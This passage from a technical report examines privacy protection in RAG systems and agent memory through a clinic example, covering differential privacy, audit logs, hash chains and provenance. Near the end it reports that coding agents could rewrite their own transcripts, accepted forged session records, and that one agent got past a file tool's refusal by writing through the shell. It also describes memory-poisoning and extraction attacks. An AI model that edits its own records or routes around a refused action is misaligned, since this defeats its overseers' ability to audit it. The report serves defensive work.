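The clinic could also spend its whole budget before anyone asks a question. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, introduced DP-SynRAG, which writes a synthetic datastore that people can then search without limit. The SAGE method also replaces documents with synthetic text, but it rewrites them one at a time, so each new passage can depend heavily on one patient. DP-SynRAG blends dozens of documents into each passage:

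1. A language model picks ten keywords from each document. The software counts them across the datastore and adds noise to the counts.
2. The most frequent keywords, 500 in the medical experiment, each define a group. A document joins at most five groups whose keywords it contains, starting with the rarest keyword.
3. Within each group, the software computes a noisy average of the embeddings and keeps roughly the 80 documents closest to it.
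4. The model rephrases all the documents in a group at the same time. For each token, the software limits how strongly any one document can favour or oppose each option, adds up the scores and samples from the result. This produces one passage of up to 70 tokens per group.
5. The model discards passages that contain nothing useful for the task.

Mori and colleagues measure privacy loss as ρ, which adds up over successive steps. The total is ρ = ρ₁ + L(ρ₂ + ρ₃), where ρ₁ covers the keyword counts, ρ₂ the selection within a group, ρ₃ the writing of one passage, and L is the largest number of groups that a document can join. This total doesn't depend on the number of groups, so writing 500 passages loses no more privacy than writing five. The total converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), so for ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻³, ρ is about 2.2. This leaves an ε of roughly 0.2 for each token, so a fact reaches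 the passage only if many documents in the group support it.

Once the synthetic datastore exists, every search and answer based on it is post-processing. Mori and colleagues compared this approach with methods that use ε = 10 for each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Invented diseases (1,000 questions) | Film recommendations (500) | Quiz questions (102) |
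|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.0 | 43.6 | 88.2 |
| Ordinary RAG | 86.2 | 70.8 | 95.1 |
| DP-SynRAG, ε = 10 in total | 61.3 | 54.1 | 91.2 |
| Grislain's method, ε = 10 per question | 48.9 | 56.8 | 84.9 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 10 per question | 24.6 | 55.8 | 94.5 |

The first column is the best evidence, because no model could have learned about the diseases in training. There, DP-SynRAG did better with a total ε of 10 than Grislain's method did with a generic total of about 10,000. The quiz questions are weak evidence, since the model could answer most of them without any documents, and DP-SynRAG's gain of 3 points was about as large as its variation between runs. When Mori and colleagues held Grislain's method to a total ε of 20, it failed completely by the time it had to answer 20 questions.

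Rare facts disappear from the synthetic datastore. With a smaller model, Phi-4-mini, DP-SynRAG named the right disease in 0.7% of cases when at most 30 documents mentioned it, 25.8% when 30 to 60 did, and 79.1% when more than 150 did. Grislain's method showed the same pattern. The clinic's synthetic notes might therefore include that patients often stop metformin because of nausea, but they would almost certainly omit Weber's request about her employer.

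DP-SynRAG also leaked far fewer patient names than ordinary RAG. When Mori and colleagues asked 100 questions of the form "Who is the patient diagnosed with" a given disease, ordinary RAG revealed 81 to 90 full names, depending on the model, and DP-SynRAG revealed about one or fewer on average. In 1,000 questions that didn't ask for names, ordinary RAG revealed 4 to 22, compared with at most 2.4 for DP-SynRAG. The few names that DP-SynRAG revealed could be coincidental matches, because the model sometimes invents names for the patients in its synthetic notes.

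The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because δ is 10⁻³ on 8,000 medical records, which would allow a system to publish eight complete records on average. That allowance covers all the answers together, whereas in a method that protects single answers, the same δ applies again to each answer.

A datastore that keeps growing is harder to protect this way. Building the synthetic version of the 8,000 records took 41 minutes on one graphics card, so computing time is a minor obstacle. Mori and colleagues suggest regenerating only the passages that new documents affect, but this means rereading the older documents grouped with the new ones, which adds to the older documents' privacy loss. If the clinic rebuilt the whole datastore every week, the total privacy loss for a note that was there all year would reach about ε = 170 by the formula above.

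### What random projection guarantees

The October 2026 method by Yao and colleagues multiplies all embeddings by a secret random matrix. It has no privacy budget to run out, but it also has no differential privacy guarantee. Yao and colleagues prove instead that the similarity between a question and a passage stays roughly the same on average, and that a passage whose embedding is very close to that of the best match has some chance of ranking above it. They argue that this possible change in ranking protects privacy because a less sensitive passage may replace a sensitive one.

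In the clinic example, this may change little. With the 100 dimensions that Yao and colleagues used, a similarity of 0.94 would typically move by about 0.01. The leaflet on metformin and the remark about Weber's nausea might swap places, but the passage with her name, at 0.80, would stay well behind them. A search for the top two passages would therefore still put the same two into the prompt. If Dr Lang asked for Weber's telephone number, the system would still find it, which a method with a small ε and δ could not allow.

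In tests, a membership attack identified between 28% and almost 100% of documents in unprotected datastores, and less than 1% with the projection. In one extraction test, an attacker asked which of two film directors was born first. The protected system gave wrong birth dates for both, which the model seems to have made up. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the answer still had the right order, but wrong dates would be a problem for a doctor who needed a patient's date of birth.

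Earlier versions of the work made different claims. Yao and Li's 2025 workshop paper, *Differentially Private Retrieval Augmented Generation with Random Projection*, promised "a rigorous privacy guarantee". The abstract of *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation with Random Projection* claims only "strong empirical privacy protection". The 2026 paper says it addresses settings where nobody requires a formal guarantee, so anyone who cites the method as differentially private is relying on the 2025 workshop paper's claim.

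### One patient with twenty records

MURAG and DP-SynRAG protect individual documents, but a patient usually has more than one. Suppose the clinic holds twenty records about Weber and uses a method with ε = 10 per document. Removing her from the datastore means removing all twenty, and each removal can change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to e¹⁰. The generic limit on ε for Weber as a person is therefore 20 × 10 = 200. If the ε of 10 covers only one answer, the limit after 100 answers is 20,000.

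The δ term grows even faster. At DPSparseVoteRAG's settings of ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴, Zhang calculates a δ of 2.2 for a person with two documents. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, the generic bound then provides no guarantee. MURAG avoids this problem because its δ is 0, but its ε limit for a person with twenty records is still 200.

These worst-case figures hold for any method, and a closer analysis of a particular method could show that it protects people better. Under the generic rule, the clinic would need to set ε to 0.5 per document to guarantee an ε of 10 for a patient with twenty records, and 0.5 is far below the values at which these methods are useful.

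Koga and colleagues assume that each document comes from a different person, and note that other cases would need a broader protected unit. Grislain suggests merging everything about a person into one document. Weber's merged record would then be ranked in searches as a single long text, and under MURAG with one permitted use, a question about her feet would also make her notes on metformin unavailable for later questions. Merging also requires knowing whom each document is about, and a note on Weber's mother that mentions Weber's diabetes is about both of them.

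Published experiments don't show how much this matters. The standard medical test set contains about 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and the papers that use it don't report how many come from the same patient.

### Sources, passages and logs

A differential privacy guarantee for answers does not cover the sources that many RAG systems list so that users can check those answers. Dr Lang would probably want to see the sources, but if the screen shows Weber's note beside a private answer, the noise in the answer no longer protects Weber. The limit that rules out a private search for real passages applies here too, so the system may display the note with a probability of at most δ, even if it chooses at random which documents to show.

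The same applies to anything else that people can see. A raw log of prompts contains the retrieved passages word for word. MURAG's accounts show which documents earlier questions used, and the system's response time could depend on what it found. The operator must keep all of these from the people whom the guarantee is meant to cover, or protect them separately. If the clinic lets an outside company inspect its logs, it needs access controls on them, because differential privacy for the answers doesn't limit what the company learns from the logs.

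DP-SynRAG can show its sources because they come from the synthetic datastore. A doctor could read the synthetic passage behind an answer but couldn't trace it to a patient. The privacy guarantee no longer holds once the software looks up a real note, for instance to confirm a detail.

### Is an epsilon of 10 enough?

Three of the five systems in Zhang's survey report their main results at ε = 10. At that value, one document can make an output about 22,000 times as likely. If the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that Weber's letter is in the clinic's datastore, one sufficiently revealing output could raise that estimate to 99.6%. At ε = 1, one output could raise it to at most 2.7%.

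In experiments, attacks did much worse than this. Koga and colleagues ran S2MIA, with one query per document, against DPSparseVoteRAG. Wu and colleagues ran the Interrogation Attack, with 30 questions per document, against MURAG and MURAG-ADA. Both teams used the medical conversations, and the attacks' AUC was between 0.61 and 0.66 without protection and between 0.45 and 0.53 at ε = 10.

The likelihood ratio of 22,000 is the most leakage the guarantee would permit, not a measure of how much occurs. The attack results show only that two existing attacks failed on one collection. The guarantee doesn't ensure that other attacks would fail, because at ε = 10 it would permit an AUC of up to 0.99995. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.73, so even a new and much better attack could not identify members reliably.

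The tests were also fairly easy for the defences. An AUC of 0.61 to 0.66 is already poor for an attack, while the Interrogation Attack scored above 0.9 on longer scientific and medical documents in its original study. Zhang adds that the documents inside and outside the datastore may have differed in content, so it is unclear how much of the AUC reflects membership.

A simple explanation for MURAG's result is its limit on how many times each document can be used. When the limit is one, the first question that retrieves a document uses it up, and the system answers the attacker's other 29 questions without that document. Any attack that needs many questions about one document should face the same obstacle, so this result is more likely to hold elsewhere. DPSparseVoteRAG has no such limit. Its ε of 10 covers the single query in the S2MIA test, but the generic bound for an attack with 30 questions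 would be 300.

Extraction tests give less reason for confidence. Yao and colleagues needed up to ten attempts per query to extract their 79 items from DPSparseVoteRAG at ε = 10 per answer. The generic bound on total ε for ten such answers is 100, so this leakage is well within the method's guarantee.

Zhang found that none of these papers justified ε = 10 by the needs of a real deployment. Koga and colleagues saw gains over the model alone mostly at ε = 10 and above, and Wu and colleagues followed their setup. So the value reflects where the methods start to be useful, not how much risk a patient should accept. At ε = 1, where the guarantee would protect Weber even from attacks not yet invented, the keyword method DP-KSA often did no better than a model without any documents.

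## Provenance tracking and audit logs

Differential privacy does not work for a search for one patient's note, because the doctor needs the note itself. For those searches the clinic relies on access controls, which do not stop a permitted user from misusing what they find. If Anna Weber's employer learns of her diagnosis, an audit log can show the clinic who retrieved her note. Provenance records, which link each stored item to its sources, help the clinic trace where else the note's contents went.

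### What to record about one retrieval

Suppose Dr Lang asks what a diabetic patient can take instead of metformin, and the search returns two passages. A useful log entry would contain the following:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Dr Lang, identified by her login |
| Time | 3 June, 9:15 |
| Question | Reference to the stored text of the question |
| Passages returned | Numbers 8 and 21, with a hash of each text |
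| Permission | "Doctors may read patient notes", version 14 of the rule |
| Destination | Passages to the company that runs the language model, answer to Dr Lang's screen |

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. Any change to the text changes the hash, so the clinic can later check whether the note it holds is the version Dr Lang received. The list of passages matters more than the question, because the question doesn't mention Weber.

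*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for rules software can check, one missing field can make a log useless for a whole class of questions. For example, if no entry in a clinic's log records the permission for a search, an auditor cannot determine whether a search broke the clinic's rules, however many searches the log contains.

Agents need longer log entries because they also act. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses eight fields: the action the model proposed, the rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had retrieved, the versions of the code, and whoever delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy.

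Many developers already collect traces, which are step-by-step records of prompts and tool calls, to find bugs. A trace often contains more private text than an audit log needs and fewer of the facts an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that writes an email, has it blocked by a policy check, and rewrites it, after which a person approves the second version. A record of only the sent email would omit the first attempt. Traces are also usually stored in ordinary files or databases that the operator can edit.

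Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of named fields with text searches of plain logs. When they looked for the safety check that had examined a destructive command, the text search returned 79 matches, one of them correct, and the named-field search returned only the correct one. They had planted the failures and written the queries themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how their recorder would compare with a commercial tracing tool.

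### Where a stored item came from

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, defines provenance as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced an item. Weber's agent, for example, wrote itself the insight "Weber has a chronic illness and avoids early meetings". The insight's provenance record might list its two sources (a remark about diabetes on 3 June and a calendar change on 4 June), the time the agent wrote it, and the fact that a language model had summarised the sources.

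*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) attaches a provenance record to every memory. The record contains the writer, a hash of the source data, a hash of the prompt at the time, a trust level, the identifiers of the parent memories and a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

The signature alone doesn't show where the content came from. If a stranger's email leads Weber's agent to write a summary containing a planted instruction, the agent signs the summary as its own work and the signature is valid. Ouyang and Hou therefore mark a memory as untrusted if it derives from an outside source, and block sensitive actions that depend on it. In a simulation without a real language model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of planted memory, and signatures combined with parent links stopped all three.

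Deciding which memories count as parents is hard because the model may have had ten memories in its prompt and used only two. Ouyang and Hou tried giving all of them equal weight, having a second model judge, and using the first model's attention. They count a link only if its estimated weight exceeds a threshold. In one simulation, the weight started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each further step, so a threshold of 0.3 would have missed the fifth link, which had a weight of 0.22. If the clinic used such links to decide what to delete, a high threshold would leave copies of Weber's diagnosis behind, and a low one would delete memories that had merely been in the same prompt.

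### Following the links to delete or correct

If Weber asks her agent to forget her diabetes, software with complete links can work through them:

1. It deletes the original remark.
2. It finds every entry, summary and insight that lists the remark as a source, then everything that lists those as sources.
3. It deletes all of these.
4. It rebuilds the summaries that also drew on other remarks, using only the sources that remain.

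A correction follows the same path, except that the software replaces the remark and rebuilds everything from the new version.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this procedure. They gave agents invented secret codes, had the software build a summary, and deleted the original message. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single direct question then recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases. Agents that had not seen the code never produced it. When the software also removed or rebuilt every summary linked to the deleted message, recovery fell to zero.

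In a second experiment, the memory held each code only as three separate parts, along with a public rule for joining them. A text search for the complete code would have found nothing, yet three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases. Deletion that followed the links removed the parts too, and again no model recovered a code. Weber's agent has the same problem with its insight about a "chronic illness".

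These zeros depend on complete provenance records. The benchmark had a full list of the sources for every summary, and each summary was just its source records joined together. A real agent paraphrases, and its software may be able to list only what was in the model's context. *MemShift* (2026) found that this kind of list only approximates what a derived item depends on.

To stop an agent from saving a deleted fact again, Saleh and colleagues keep a keyed hash of the deleted value, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and refuse to store any value whose hash matches. The filter only catches exact text, so changing the capitalisation gets past it.

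*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these measures in a memory for coding agents. A language model proposes facts, and fixed rules decide which value is current. The memory stores each fact with the events it came from and the period in which it held. If Weber changed clinics, such a memory would close the old clinic's entry and open a new one, but could still show where she was treated in May.

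A deletion erases past values and the raw conversation turns that mention them, leaves a marker without the value, and prevents the software from loading the same events again. In tests on invented projects, no deleted value reached the model, even when the user only described the fact to forget. Earlier snapshots, cached answers and run logs are not affected. Islam and colleagues did not measure how much useful conversation deletions remove.

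### Four levels of protection for a log

Someone who misuses patient notes may also try to change the log. Nian and colleagues grade logs by how well they resist this:

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | None | Anyone with write access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | The system does not allow anyone to delete or reorder entries | The entries contain nothing that would reveal a change by someone who gets around the system |
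| 2, hash-chained | Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it | Someone who controls the whole log can recompute every hash |
| 3, signed | Outsiders can check the entries with a public key | Whoever holds the secret key can sign a false version |

A hash chain computes the hash of each entry eᵢ from the previous hash and the entry itself: hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where ‖ joins the two. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256 for H, but a toy version can use the remainder after dividing by 997.

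Suppose each entry has six digits: one for the staff member, two for the passage and three for the time. Dr Lang is number 4, Ms Roth is number 7, and passage 21 is Weber's note. The chain starts from 000.

| Entry | Digits | Previous hash and entry joined | Remainder (hash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dr Lang, passage 21, 9:15 | 421915 | 000421915 | 184 |
| 2. Ms Roth, passage 21, 9:40 | 721940 | 184721940 | 771 |
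| 3. Dr Lang, passage 35, 9:52 | 435952 | 771435952 | 223 |

A faulty permission rule let Ms Roth retrieve Weber's note. To hide this, an administrator changes passage 21 in the second entry to passage 08, the parking information. The entry becomes 708940, and 184708940 leaves a remainder of 732, which no longer matches the stored hash of 771. If the administrator changes the stored hash to 732 as well, the third entry stops matching, because 732435952 leaves 869 and the log has 223. The administrator could also replace 223 with 869, making the whole log consistent. But if an outside auditor had noted the last hash, 223, that morning, the auditor could still detect the change by comparing the two.

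The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could easily find a false entry with the right hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find such an entry for it.

A hash chain can't reveal that the last entry in a log was deleted, because the remaining hashes still match their entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the final event each time. Hashing events in sealed batches of 100 detected all of them. To detect two conflicting versions of the same log, they also had to publish the batch hashes outside the operator's control. They used a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

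The clinic could instead send its latest hash to an auditor every evening, which would disclose nothing about patients. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that if the operator controls the log, everyone else still has to trust the operator. Adding signatures later doesn't prove that earlier entries are intact, since Nian and colleagues note that a signature cannot show whether somebody changed a log before signing it.

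### What logging costs

Nian and colleagues report measurements for Aegis, a system that some of them had built earlier. Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans the arguments for signs of danger, applies the operator's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for 5% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 1%. Users would hardly notice this, since a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

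Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set. It also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), which were simple operations such as database queries and file reads. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 calls a day would have about one wrongly stopped. A system that only recorded calls would avoid these errors, because they come from checking the calls. The researchers tested their own tool on their own examples, so the measured delay is probably more reliable than the attack results.

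The overheads reported for other designs differ greatly because the studies measure different things. *Governed MCP* (2026) writes its log inside an operating system's kernel. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that hash-chained recording was 93 times slower than adding items to a list in memory, though it still handled 44,600 events per second. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured a system that answers only after the database has safely saved each entry.

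| System | What the measurement covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Governed MCP | Hash-chained entry | 0.73 microseconds |
| AuditWeave | Hash-chained entry, one processor core | about 22 microseconds |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Structured, hash-chained entry in sealed batches | 48 microseconds, against 20 for plain text |
| Aegis | Checking the call and recording it | 8.3 milliseconds |
| Shaw's system | Checking the call and saving the entry before answering | 58.5 calls per second for each customer |

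Computing hashes takes little time. Most of the overhead comes from checking the call and making sure the entry survives a crash. In Shaw's system, saving the entry took about 45% of the server's time per call at low load. A clinic with 20 questions a day would never reach the system's limit, but a service with thousands of busy users sharing one chain might.

Shaw also showed why it can be worth waiting for the database to save each log entry. Across 70 runs with 13 kinds of deliberate fault, such as crashes and full disks, every answer that reached a user had a log entry. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before saving them, crashes erased seven decisions in five runs, but every hash chain still passed its checks.

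The log also held entries for 287 requests that never received an answer and 4,548 whose answers came too late for the software to use. An entry therefore shows that the system allowed a retrieval, but not that anybody saw the passage. An operator also has to choose what happens when the log is unavailable. Shaw's system can either refuse the call or let it run and leave a marker. By default it lets the call run, which a hospital might reasonably prefer in an emergency.

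An audit log takes little storage if it leaves out full text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a run with a thousand events of 512 bytes each would take half a megabyte.

### What a log can establish

An extraction attack can consist entirely of questions that look harmless individually. Detectors that judge the wording of a series of questions missed most of the IKEA attack. A log that lists the returned passages lets the clinic count how many different patients' notes each login has retrieved. If doctors normally retrieve notes on 30 patients a week, a login that retrieves 600 stands out however its questions are worded. An attacker who stayed close to 30 patients a week would not stand out, but would need much longer to copy the datastore.

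After a leak, the same list shows who may have been affected. If an intruder used Dr Lang's password for three days, the clinic can look up every passage retrieved under her login and warn those patients. Without the list, it would have to warn everyone or guess. Some of the patients it warns may not have been affected, because the model may not have repeated every passage it received. For agents, the hashes of retrieved sources let an investigator find every action an agent took after reading a planted email.

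Provenance tracking and audit logs cannot undo a leak, and some leaks never reach the log. For example, a thief who copies the files from a disk makes no retrieval request, so there is none to log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they guarantee the integrity of the events their recorder receives, but not that it receives all of them.

The log is also of little use if the agent under investigation can write to it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each keeps a transcript of its session, which is often the only record of what it did. In the mode with the fewest permission checks, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Only a filter on one kind of shell command stopped Gemini CLI from doing the same, and its developers had not designed that filter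 to protect the transcript.

The researchers then added a forged record to each saved session. All three agents loaded the record as a message from the user when the session was resumed, in eight of eight runs each. The researchers tested whether a protection existed, not how often an attack would succeed, and a forger would need write access to the user's files.

A hash chain in the same folder would not help, because the agent could recompute it as the administrator did in the three-entry example. Li and colleagues call for an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent. The log must also cover every route to the data. In their tests, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, and the model then wrote the file through the command line. A log of only the file tool's calls would have missed that write.

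### The log as a second private datastore

A log that keeps full questions and passages collects the most private parts of the datastore in one place. If 200 searches return Weber's note, the log holds 200 copies of it, and people who cannot open patient records may be able to open the log. The questions are private too. "Has Anna Weber told her employer about her diabetes?" gives away her diagnosis even if the search finds nothing. Li and colleagues found the same effect on a small scale when a note they deleted from an agent's memory survived in its transcript. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in laws such as the EU's GDPR that organisations should keep no more personal data than they need. They don't propose a worked-out solution.

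An unalterable log also makes legitimate deletion difficult. If the clinic erased the second entry in the three-entry log at Weber's request, the chain would break, and checking software could not distinguish the erasure from tampering. Ding and colleagues want deletions to reach every derived copy and provenance to survive every change, but a log that keeps the full text forever meets only the provenance requirement. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, treat a memory as forgotten once the agent can no longer act on it, even if an audit store keeps it. That is good enough for an outdated hotel booking, but not for a diagnosis that Weber wants erased.

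The usual response is to keep private text out of the chain. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the chain covers short records that contain an identifier, a time, the tool's name and a hash of the content. The software stores the content itself elsewhere. Once the clinic has deleted Weber's note and the table that links passage 21 to her, the log entry reveals little.

An attacker can recover predictable text from its hash by guessing. For example, someone with the hash of a date of birth can hash every date in the past century, about 36,500 of them, and see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this unless the attacker has the key. Identifiers in the log can still reveal private information while they can be linked to the patient. A log might show that a psychiatrist opens the same patient's file every Tuesday, even if it contains none of the notes. If the log stores only the hash of a question,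 an investigator cannot read what somebody asked, which may be the main point in dispute.

Encryption keeps the text available until someone destroys the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can read only those three. The software derives each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. Destroying one event's key does not make that event unreadable, because the software can derive the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator must destroy or replace the batch key, which affects up to 100 events in their main setup. By their formula, anyone who still had the master secret could recreate the batch key too.

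The clinic would do better with a separate random key for each patient. Destroying Weber's key would make every logged copy of her text unreadable, including those in backups, and the hash chain would remain valid. The chain should contain hashes of the encrypted text, because hashes of the original text, which the Agent Flight Recorder uses, could still let someone confirm a correct guess after the key was gone. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone can link the remaining data to a person, and how long the operator keeps it.

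The simplest response is to limit how long entries are kept, which a hash chain allows. If the clinic deletes the first entry of the three-entry log but keeps its hash, 184, it can still check the other two. *aiAuthZ* (2026) clears the encrypted content when its retention period ends and keeps the rest of each entry, so the whole chain can still be checked.

However, a 30-day log would cover only a small part of an extraction that lasted a year. Counting patients per login requires only identifiers, so the clinic could erase the encrypted text after a month and keep the identifiers longer. The law sets a minimum retention period for some systems (see "Why research prototypes usually lack these protections").

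## Why research prototypes usually lack these protections

Recording a retrieval usually takes milliseconds or less, and ordinary databases have offered permission checks and access logs for decades. Agents and RAG systems released with research papers seldom include either, and differential privacy is rarer still. Nobody appears to have counted how many released prototypes have any of the three, so the evidence has to come from surveys of papers, a scan of source code and the documentation of individual systems.

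### What researchers write about

The nearest thing to a count is the June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues, who collected 435 works on agents whose memory lasts between sessions. They labelled each work with the one or more stages of a memory's life it covers.

| Stage | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
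| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

The share of works that dealt with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in the first half of 2026. Rollback means restoring an earlier state after a bad record, or undoing what the agent did because of it.

The sample is not random, because Ding and colleagues added 171 of the works through searches aimed at governance, deletion, rollback and neighbouring fields such as databases, where they expected to find little. Their targeted searches together raised the share of works on governance from about a sixth to about a third. A neutral search would probably have found even less on auditing, which strengthens the evidence of neglect. The evidence of recent progress is less reliable, because the targeted searches looked for work from 2024 to 2026 and may account for part of the rise since 2023.

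The labels are uncertain too. A second person labelled 236 of the works without seeing the first set of labels, and the two people agreed on 82% of the decisions about stages, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect). Of the 19 works that at least one of them marked as dealing with rollback, both marked 11. The figure of 27 could easily be wrong by several works, but errors of that size would not eliminate the tenfold difference between retrieval and rollback.

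More basically, a label describes a paper's topic rather than what its software does. An auditing benchmark can count among the 88 even if it keeps no log, and a prototype may keep a log that its paper never mentions. There is no label for differential privacy.

Nian and colleagues used Agent Audit to scan six open-source projects, including Generative Agents and the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program, which some of them had helped to write, searches source code for known kinds of flaw without running the code. It reported 617 findings and rated 44% of them critical. Of all the findings, 64% concerned tools that accept whatever text the model passes to them. The program put only 134 findings in its highest confidence tier.

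The scan measured security flaws, so it can't show how many of the six projects keep a log. A project could record everything or nothing, however many flaws it has. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a system which doesn't check what goes into its tools can't produce a trustworthy record of what the tools did. Their comparison of published methods for evaluating, monitoring and holding agents to account is more relevant. Only two of those methods protected their records against alteration.

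Bodea and colleagues found the same pattern while choosing papers for their review of RAG privacy. Their searches returned papers that described RAG systems for highly privacy-sensitive uses but only mentioned privacy as a concern. They excluded these papers as irrelevant and did not report how many there were.

### What four well-known systems contain

The code released with Generative Agents is a typical research prototype. Letta and Mem0, two of the memory systems tested in *HEAMS*, began closer to research and now also run as servers. Zep sells agent memory to companies. The entries below come from the Generative Agents code and the three vendors' documentation, chiefly Letta's *Self-hosting*, Mem0's *Open Source Overview* and Zep's *Governance*.

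| System | Who can reach the memories | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Anyone who can open the files | The time of each memory's latest retrieval |
| Letta on one computer | Anyone who can open the user's files | Messages and changes to memory files |
| Letta as a server | Anyone with the server's token | Messages and changes to memory files |
| Mem0 as a library | Whoever the surrounding program admits | Changes to memories |
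| Mem0 as a server | Holders of keys issued to each user | Requests to the server as well |
| Zep | People and agents that the customer's rules admit | Audit logs and request logs |

Differential privacy does not appear among the features of any of the four.

Generative Agents stores only the most recent time each memory was retrieved, because its recency score doesn't use earlier ones, so it keeps no history of reads. This harms nobody, because its characters are fictional. But developers have reused its method of ranking memories in assistants for real people, and that method does not include a log of retrievals.

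Letta keeps an agent's memory in git, which tracks changes to files, so a user can see how a memory changed but not which memories the agent has read. When Letta runs as a server for other programs, a single token gives access to it, and Letta tells developers to keep that token inside their own application. The application would then have to distinguish between users such as Dr Lang and Ms Roth. An older version of the server, which Letta no longer maintains, had a single password.

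Mem0 added protections as it moved from a library towards a service. Earlier versions of its server let anyone in if the operator had not set an administrator key, but authentication is now on by default. According to Mem0, the server's routes for logins, keys and request logs are also new. The quickest way to upgrade is to set one administrator key for everyone, but the server treats requests made with that key as the administrator's and doesn't link them to a user. A clinic that upgraded this way would have a log showing that somebody searched for Weber, but not who searched.

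*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, says that operators who want to audit what enters an agent's memory have to build the means themselves, and that the framework can bypass what they build. Mem0's request log partly meets this need by recording that a write request arrived, but it doesn't let anyone compare the old and new versions and approve the change. Even Zep's controls end at retrieval, and the customer's application has to decide what may enter memory and what the agent may do.

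### When the owner is the only reader

Leaving out access control and audit logs is sensible for a prototype agent that runs on its only user's laptop, along with its language model, and never goes online. Nobody else queries the agent or reads its answers, so there is no one for a permission check to block, and a log would record only the user's own reads. A log also wouldn't protect the data if the laptop were stolen, though disk encryption would help.

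Most useful agents soon go beyond these limits. If the model runs elsewhere, the prompt carries Weber's memories to its provider, and Letta warns users that a local setup doesn't change this. One more command makes the same agent reachable through Slack. Paul's coffee-shop website and the malicious weather service of Gao and colleagues didn't need to log in to anyone's memory, because the owner's agent fetched the data for them. Weber's agent also stores her mother's emails and remarks about her manager, though neither her mother nor her manager agreed to have this information stored.

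Some developers think personal users need less protection than companies. *Self-hosters*, a post on Letta's forum, says that running an agent's tools without isolating them from the server's passwords and keys is probably not an issue for most personal users but is one for a business. However, the size of the organisation is a poor guide to the risk, because a personal agent that reads email from strangers is also open to attack.

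The argument does not hold for prototypes with several users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests with invented users in which a pooled memory returned one person's entries to another. Each of three measures blocked the leak: splitting the store, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of each result before it reached the model. A prototype that puts several people's memories in one store needs only one of these, so difficulty is a weak reason for omitting all three.

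### What differential privacy would do to a personal memory

There are much better reasons to leave differential privacy out of a personal agent. If the guarantee covers single documents, the agent can't reliably repeat facts that appear only once, and most of Weber's facts appear only once.

If the guarantee covers everything about a person, it compares the agent with one whose memory is empty, because all the memories are Weber's. With a strict privacy budget, the two agents would have to write much the same messages, so the agent could make little use of what it had stored about her.

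The noise added for differential privacy also doesn't depend on who receives the information. A sentence about a user's diabetes appointment belongs in a message to her doctor but not in one to her manager. Differential privacy limits how much the sentence can depend on her records in both cases, so it can't block one message and allow the other, as a rule about recipients could.

None of this applies to questions about groups of people, and many RAG experiments use collections that would suit such questions. The usual objection here is that each private answer takes dozens of model runs and uses up part of a privacy budget. That objection holds for methods that protect every answer separately, but it is weak against DP-SynRAG, which uses its budget once to produce synthetic text. For a fixed collection and questions about groups, better reasons to hesitate are that the synthetic text loses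 rare facts and that these methods become useful at an ε of 10, where the privacy guarantee is weak.

Timing explains some of the gap. Generative Agents came out in 2023, and the private RAG methods described earlier date from 2024 or later, so there was little to adopt at the time.

### What benchmarks reward

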